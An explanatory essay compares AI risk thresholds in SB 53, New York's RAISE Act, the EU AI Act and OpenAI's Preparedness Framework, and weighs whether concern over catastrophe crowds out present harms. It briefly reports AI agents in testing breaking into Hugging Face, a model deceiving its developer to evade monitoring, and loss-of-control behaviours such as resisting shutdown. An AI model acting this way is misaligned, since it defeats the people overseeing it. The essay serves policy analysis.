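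New York now uses the same threshold as California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law replaced this term with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's definition, including its threshold of 50. The amendment's text, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches SB 53 almost word for word, though companies get 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Matching California lets a company use one set of definitions in both states, but the change was not based on new evidence that harm becomes catastrophic at 50 deaths.

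Neither law gives a number for probability. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act set a narrower standard for liability, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. The "foreseeable and material" standard is easier to meet, since a company can foresee an accident it thinks improbable. But someone still has to decide whether, for example, a one-in-10,000 chance is material.

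Size and probability are also separate tests, and nobody multiplies them as one would to find an expected value. Consider three invented risks from a frontier model, each of a kind that the laws cover:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Could it pass the 50-person test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people | 100 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 chance of killing 60 people | 6 | Yes |
| Certainty of killing 40 people | 40 | No |

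The third risk has more than six times the expected deaths of the second, but it can't be catastrophic under either law. Excluding it would be absurd when ranking which risks to reduce first, but it makes more sense when choosing which scenarios a company must plan for, because ordinary criminal and safety law already forbids actions that are certain to kill 40 people.

### Two European tests

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no number for either. It has two tests for significance, one for the most capable general-purpose models and one for particular uses of AI.

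Under the EU AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if the danger is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from how widely people use the model, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with it, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code set their own measurable levels of risk and explain why they find the remaining risk acceptable.

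This definition covers more than the American one, since a model could damage fundamental rights without killing anyone. It is also harder to apply, because counting can't settle whether an effect on society is significant, and two companies could look at the same evidence and disagree.

The other test is based on what people use a system for. The Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A provider can argue that its product should be exempt because it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance if it only converts files from one format to another. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Software that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them, so the biased hiring tool would be high-risk even if only one firm used it.

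OSHA lost its case because it had assumed that benzene was dangerous and left industry to prove otherwise. European lawmakers deliberately took a similar approach, deciding in advance that some uses deserved concern and leaving companies that disagree to argue why theirs don't. Regulators then don't have to prove harm to each group of applicants, but some companies will have to meet unnecessary requirements for harmless products.

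### What OpenAI chooses to track

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. The framework focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is close to Kahane's idea that things merit attention in proportion to their importance.

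OpenAI tracks an AI ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

Only some of these criteria concern significance. Being able to measure an ability affects what OpenAI can usefully do, but not how bad the result would be. The "net new" criterion is about what difference AI makes, which the foundation also considered for voice-cloning fraud. The list is therefore partly a list of priorities, and it can leave out an enormous risk.

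Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities from its tracked categories to its research categories, which it studies without setting formal thresholds. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it couldn't fully study the problem, and that anyone building a bomb would still need materials that are very hard to get. It didn't claim that nuclear weapons had become less deadly.

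The three categories OpenAI still tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and each has two thresholds. In the first category, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and its policy is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

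These thresholds are based on what a model can do, because future deaths can't be counted. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was likewise whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Judging whether that ability would lead to thousands of deaths requires guessing who would use the model, what else they would need and who might stop them.

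According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold for these abilities when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It therefore accepts the kind of burden that OSHA wasn't allowed to put on the oil industry. A company is free to do this with its own products, but it can also change its mind. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

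This makes some sense, because OpenAI's caution prevents less harm if criminals can use another company's model. But if every company reasoned this way, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful one.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also used to track persuasion, the risk that a model would be very good at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. It dropped this category in April 2025, arguing that the risks of persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It still forbids people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates attempts to use them for covert influence. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories.

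The decision follows fairly naturally from the criteria. A false story that changes a few thousand votes kills nobody directly, and a country can correct it or hold another election. The combined harm of many such stories is harder to dismiss. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, specialists ranked large-scale disinformation third among the risks that most concerned them. A government that came to power through deception could also do irreversible damage.

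OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, has since brought persuasion back. It lists harmful manipulation as one of the company's four systemic risks, as the European Code does, although OpenAI's other policy leaves it out. The framework's numerical threshold is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

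In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the policy dates from December 2023. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections that start in research and continue after release. OpenAI is moving towards controlling models while it is still building them, and not only when it is about to release them.

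### The three risks under each test

The table below compares the main thresholds.

| Test | People harmed | Damage | Single incident? | How probability enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| EU systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No | Effects must be actual or reasonably foreseeable |
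| EU high-risk uses | No figure | No figure | No | Lawmakers presume the risk for listed uses, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but harm must be immediate or beyond repair | There must be a plausible route to harm |

The hiring software, the fraud and the loss of control fare very differently under them:

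| Risk | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software at one firm | Not covered | High-risk use | Not tracked |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Not covered in ordinary cases | Not among the Code's four risks | Not tracked |
| Loss of control | Covered if one incident could do enough harm | Systemic risk | Partly tracked |

Loss of control is covered best, though even OpenAI tracks only part of it. AI that speeds up AI research is one of OpenAI's tracked categories. The company is still researching the danger that a model might copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, because it thinks the accounts of how this would lead to severe harm aren't yet mature enough to set thresholds.

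The programme officer's million-dollar grant is meant to protect people from losing their savings to telephone fraud, which none of these tests clearly covers. Ordinary voice-cloning fraud doesn't qualify under the American laws because each theft is far too small, a human criminal is directing it, and the cloning software probably isn't a frontier model. An AI system that stole more than $1 billion in one operation without human oversight could qualify, since theft by deception is on the list.

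She has no reason to take her money back. Fraud is already a crime, and a law about frontier models isn't a ranking of everything that harms people. A harm can be significant even if it falls outside a statute's definition of "catastrophic".

### Harms that are small each time

Suppose that criminals with cloned voices steal $8,000 from each of 250,000 people in a year. Together the victims lose

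250,000 × $8,000 = $2 billion,

but no single theft comes near the $1 billion threshold. An AI system that destroyed $1.1 billion of property in one cyberattack would cross it, with little more than half the damage. Yearly losses of $2 billion aren't far-fetched, since some AI risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year when Saeri and colleagues designed their survey.

There are good reasons for counting single incidents, mainly clarity. If a power station explodes, investigators can usually find out whether an AI system was involved and how many people died. With 250,000 thefts, they would have to work out which ones involved AI, whose model the criminals had used, and how much they would have stolen without it. A company can't be expected to know when the thefts pass a billion dollars.

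Officials also have limited time. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review every critical safety incident report that frontier developers submit. If companies had to report each suspected scam, a report about a model helping someone make a virus could wait behind thousands of others.

Other laws cover many of the smaller harms. Employers can face discrimination claims over biased hiring, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm, points out that most state laws and proposals on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. On this view, the narrowness of SB 53 and RAISE is not a fault, because they fill a gap that other laws leave.

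But this defence works only if the other laws are effective, and the existence of a law against a harm is weak evidence that anyone is preventing it. Fraud law punishes the criminal, who may be in another country and impossible to find, while the company that makes the voice-cloning tool may be the only one able to make it harder to misuse. A job applicant who never gets an interview may not know that software rejected her.

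It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. If a gang uses an AI system to steal from 250,000 people by phone in one weekend, a prosecutor could call that one operation or 250,000 thefts. That choice could decide whether the loss is catastrophic under the law, although the victims lose the same amount either way. A rule of ignoring small probabilities has the same weakness, because its result also depends on how events are grouped.

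Applying a single-incident rule to every risk would exclude serious harms such as road deaths. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, nearly all in crashes that kill one or two. If governments had acted only on crashes that killed more than 50 people, they would have had almost no reason to require seat belts. They investigate plane crashes much more thoroughly than car crashes, but they also track total road deaths each year and regulate cars accordingly.

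AI laws could do the same for harms that build up slowly. A regulator could publish an annual estimate of the total harm and act when it became too large. The estimate would be rough, but the regulator wouldn't need to trace every theft to a particular model. A single-incident threshold still makes sense for deciding what a company must report within days.

SB 53 doesn't provide for revising the line in this way. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but it doesn't have to advise on the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law is more flexible, since its new oversight office must include any recommended changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2028.

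### When a small harm is evidence of a large risk

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody died, and the break-in was far below the thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI still stopped many of its research models from running code or using the internet (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it was also delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

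OpenAI paused training partly because of the break-in, but it also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it named the break-in as one of two developments that had made stronger safeguards more urgent. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that has made that mistake once gives people reason to doubt its other judgements about what its models can do.

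A simple calculation shows how much a minor incident can matter as evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's controls are weak. She expects weak controls to allow a break-in within a year with a probability of 50%, and strong ones with a probability of 5%. Once a break-in has happened, the chance that the controls are weak becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

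Even if the break-in did very little damage, she should now think a disaster much more likely if weak controls could one day lead to one. The size of the increase depends on her starting estimates, and if the break-in would have been just as likely under strong controls, it should not change her mind at all.

Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is when a model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring. The company must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. A company could therefore have a serious warning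 and still be unsure whether it had to tell the state.

OpenAI has since called for changes to SB 53 that would require companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such a rule would help officials learn from failures that hurt nobody, but only if companies also had to report what they found.

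## Does attention to catastrophic AI risk crowd out present harms?

SB 53 and similar laws leave other laws to deal with most of the harm AI already does, and those laws may or may not work. Some critics see this as part of a wider problem, in which talk of catastrophe takes attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Many of them add that present harms matter more anyway.

Whether catastrophic risks matter more than present harms is a separate question from whether attention to them crowds out work on present harms. A funder could think loss of control matters far more than biased hiring software and still find that discussing it has left less time for addressing the bias, while a funder who thinks the bias matters more could find no such effect. The first question depends partly on moral questions and disputed probabilities. The second is a factual question about where voters,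 legislators and funders have directed their attention.

The word "distraction" implies both that attention has moved away from present harms and that it has moved to something less important. A doctor who leaves a cut finger to treat a cardiac arrest isn't distracted. So evidence that present harms had lost attention wouldn't show that the shift was a mistake. Present harms could also be getting too little attention even if they had lost none.

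### What the critics say

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They complained the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media, and warned that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They also thought talk of powerful digital minds makes people hold the software responsible instead of the companies that build it.

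Thorstad, who doubts that longtermism applies to many decisions, makes a similar case in a blog post summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). He argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harm they do now, and that politicians talk about it to divert attention from their own failures.

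Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how attention could shift away from present harms even if nobody intended it. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study everything, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Legislators might also write rules for the wrong danger. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help stop a rogue system from spreading, but they could make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies.

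Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but not the reverse. Limited attention alone doesn't explain this asymmetry, since an hour that a regulator spends on bias is also an hour not spent on loss of control. Their further reason is that solving present problems such as manipulation would also make extinction less likely. A reader commenting on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues the opposite, that halting the most dangerous development would allow more time to deal with bias and unemployment, whereas fixing bias would leave the larger danger in place.

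Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction by AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, mainly because they think it very unlikely, but they don't want research on existential risk to stop. Their case depends partly on that judgement of likelihood. A reader who thought extinction fairly likely could accept everything they say about limited attention and still want more of it to go to existential risk.

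AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, is more pessimistic about combining the two concerns. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present and long-term risks could inform each other. They think this no longer holds once people treat existential risk as categorically more important, because countless future lives will always outweigh a violation of someone's rights today in an expected-value calculation. As evidence that resources have moved, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a technology adviser with a senator who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI.

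This is a fair criticism of a funder who follows strong longtermism without limits, but not of people who worry about catastrophe because it could kill those alive now. The $336 million is also weak evidence of crowding out unless we know where the money would have gone otherwise. Much of Open Philanthropy's other giving went to global health and farm animals, so the money for AI safety may have come at the expense of those causes and not of work on biased algorithms. Similarly, the fellowship shows that people worried about catastrophe had access to a senator, but not that he neglected anything as a result.

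### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues put the critics' case into a formal version that they call the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets AI companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
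2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect in the first premise happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Is talk of existential risk the cause? | Would it distract? |
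|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has risen | No evidence of this | Not shown |
| Executives dominate the debate | They are prominent but not alone | Their existing power is a likelier cause | It could |
| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they played down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Evidence up to 2024 suggests not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

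They are most convincing about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than worry about extinction does. The release attracted investors and also made more people worry about extinction, so funding and worry could have grown together without either causing the other.

They point out that academics, politicians and charities, as well as executives, signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Tobacco and energy companies gained influence over policy by playing down the dangers of their products, which shows that companies don't need to talk about extinction to gain influence, though doing so could still add to it.

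Their evidence about how companies frame the debate is thinner. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety. Google's response shows that a company will act on a present harm that embarrasses it, but it doesn't show what companies tell legislators in private. A company could also stop its staff from raising safety concerns while its chief executive gave speeches about superintelligence.

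Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about politicians comes from the actions of two, President Biden and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. Someone who starts reading about extinction may go on to read about fraud. They accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. But they conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

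That is weaker than saying it is false. The formal version is also easier to defeat than it needs to be, because its first premise asserts all four effects, while a critic needs only one that is real and large. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked Gebru's reply. His affiliation is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less of a stake in the answer, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

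### What headlines did to people's worries

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

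Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. (The first experiment asked only about capability, and the second split this into likelihood and impact.)

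Here is how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings:

| Rating | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, not significant | +0.11, not significant |

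"Not significant" here means that the result fell short of the usual statistical standard after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

The existential headlines fairly reliably made people think AI more capable of existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but most rose slightly. Only one result supports the critics, a 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05), which is not enough reason to dismiss it. A stronger reason for doubt is that no such fall appeared in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random.

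People also remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, even after reading about extinction. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the findings "rather definitive" and claims they show that headlines about existential risk clearly increase concern about immediate harms. The third experiment doesn't support that claim. The findings are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline crowds out other worries, at least for the few minutes before people answer a survey. Months of such headlines might have a different effect.

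Rating scales also don't require participants to trade one risk off against another, as a minister must when dividing up parliamentary time. A participant can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten. Hoes is careful about this in comments published by the University of Zurich, saying only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once argued that attention to catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him distinguishing the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that influence policy. He doesn't think distraction has happened among coalitions either, because safety groups and ethics groups have often benefited from each other's efforts, even while refusing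 to work together.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, describes the question as contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question, according to the review.

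### Where institutions put their attention

A December 2023 review of the evidence, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, covered policies, internet searches, social media followers, funding and the history of environmentalism. Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress dealt with present harms. Searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen after extinction risk from AI became news that spring, and prominent critics of AI companies gained followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

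The review found some evidence that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered extinction-related subjects. The organisers replied that an international meeting should deal with global dangers and that countries could handle bias and misinformation through their own laws and existing international processes. The evidence from environmentalism was also mixed. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and may get too little attention compared with climate change, but rich countries mostly turned to climate change after they had begun to clean up their air.

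These trends are hard to interpret because nearly everything to do with AI was growing in 2023. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI's dangers one year and 300 the next, and the number on present harms rises from 80 to 150. Coverage of present harms has nearly doubled, but its share has fallen from 80% to 50%. We cannot tell from either figure how many articles on present harms there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

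Some of the evidence is also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Newsom's veto is weaker evidence against crowding out now that California has enacted SB 53. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown several-fold, and people who worry about loss of control can now cite a real event, the Hugging Face break-in. If attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to present harms, the effect should be easier to find now than it was in 2023.

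More recent counts don't show catastrophic risk crowding out present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state committees on AI with research on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports, and overreliance on AI in decisions in 27%. Loss of control looks like the neglected subject in these committees, since none of their reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with people's, while 48% of the research papers did.

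*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranked existential risks fifth of six categories in news coverage, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-related risks and ahead of environmental harm. Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed.

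Present harms can also crowd out one another. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. But when members discussed regulation and restriction, they talked most about protecting copyright, the media and creative work (36.1%), ahead of software that manages workers. Workers managed by software may have lost more attention to the creative industries than to concerns about extinction.

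These counts measure what people talked about, so we can't tell from them how much more the committees would have written about bias if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

### Europe and California

At first glance, the EU seems to have let catastrophic risk crowd out present harms, as critics fear. Under the original timetable of its AI Act, many duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission was due to gain powers at the same time to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk from the most powerful models. Those powers took effect, but an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. A woman whom biased hiring software marks down will therefore wait longer for the Act's protection.

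However, the same amending law also banned AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are present harms. Lawmakers preoccupied with catastrophe would have had little reason to add those bans. The postponement could also have had other causes, such as lobbying by employers or a wish to reduce the burden on business. The high-risk rules affect many companies and the systemic-risk rules only a few, so a government that wanted to please business would postpone the high-risk rules even if it wasn't worried about loss of control.

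California legislators passed laws on frontier models and on AI in the workplace in the same session. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that attention to catastrophic risk leaves no room for anything else. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the workplace law might have been stricter if its supporters hadn't had to share the legislature's time. The passage of both laws is also consistent with the opposite possibility, that the workplace law might have failed if warnings about frontier models hadn't made members take AI seriously.

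To tell whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms, we would need to know what legislators would have done without it. Researchers could gather evidence by comparing similar states where a frontier AI bill did and didn't reach the agenda, or by asking legislative staff which bills they dropped to make time for it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

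### When the concerns compete and when they help each other

Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms compete directly when they draw on the same fixed budget. If a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI, whatever it spends on loss of control reduces what it can spend on fraud. But if the money for loss of control would otherwise have gone to malaria, spending it this way takes nothing from work on fraud.

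Catastrophic risks and present harms can also compete within a single bill. A sponsor who needs three more votes may drop a clause on hiring software to save one on dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* adds that when advocates list several dangers, opponents tend to attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Separate bills, like California's, reduce both problems, though they still take up legislators' time.

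A company's testing team faces the same limit on a smaller scale. If five people have one week to test a model before its release, each day they spend checking whether it helps with biological weapons leaves less time to check whether it gives women lower scores. More staff would ease the conflict, but the company may not be able to find them.

Competition is weaker when the two kinds of work share costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor needs $600,000 to get secure access to a model and its records, and then $200,000 to test it for bias or $200,000 to test it for dangerous capabilities. Two separate audits would cost

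2 × ($600,000 + $200,000) = $1.6 million,

while a joint audit would cost

$600,000 + $200,000 + $200,000 = $1 million.

A regulator with $1 million can afford only one of the separate audits, but she can afford a joint audit that includes both sets of tests. If access cost almost nothing and each set of tests cost $800,000, a joint audit would save very little and she would have to choose between the two sets.

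Reducing a present harm might also make a catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues suggest one route, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against larger threats. Nobody has measured how strong such links are, so they give a funder reason to look for projects that serve both purposes, but not to assume that every project against bias also makes a catastrophe less likely.

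The programme officer's fraud grant could be one of these projects. Richards and colleagues think the obvious way to prepare for an AI system that manipulates people is to get better at stopping human scammers who already use AI to do it. A bank clerk who has learned to ring a customer back before moving money will be harder to fool, whether the caller is a person or an AI system. But the same habit is unlikely to stop a system far more capable than any criminal.

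Incident reports can also help with both concerns, because a record of how a model got round its controls is useful both to people investigating a theft and to people worried about loss of control. The two groups can share a reporting office as long as it has enough staff to read the reports.
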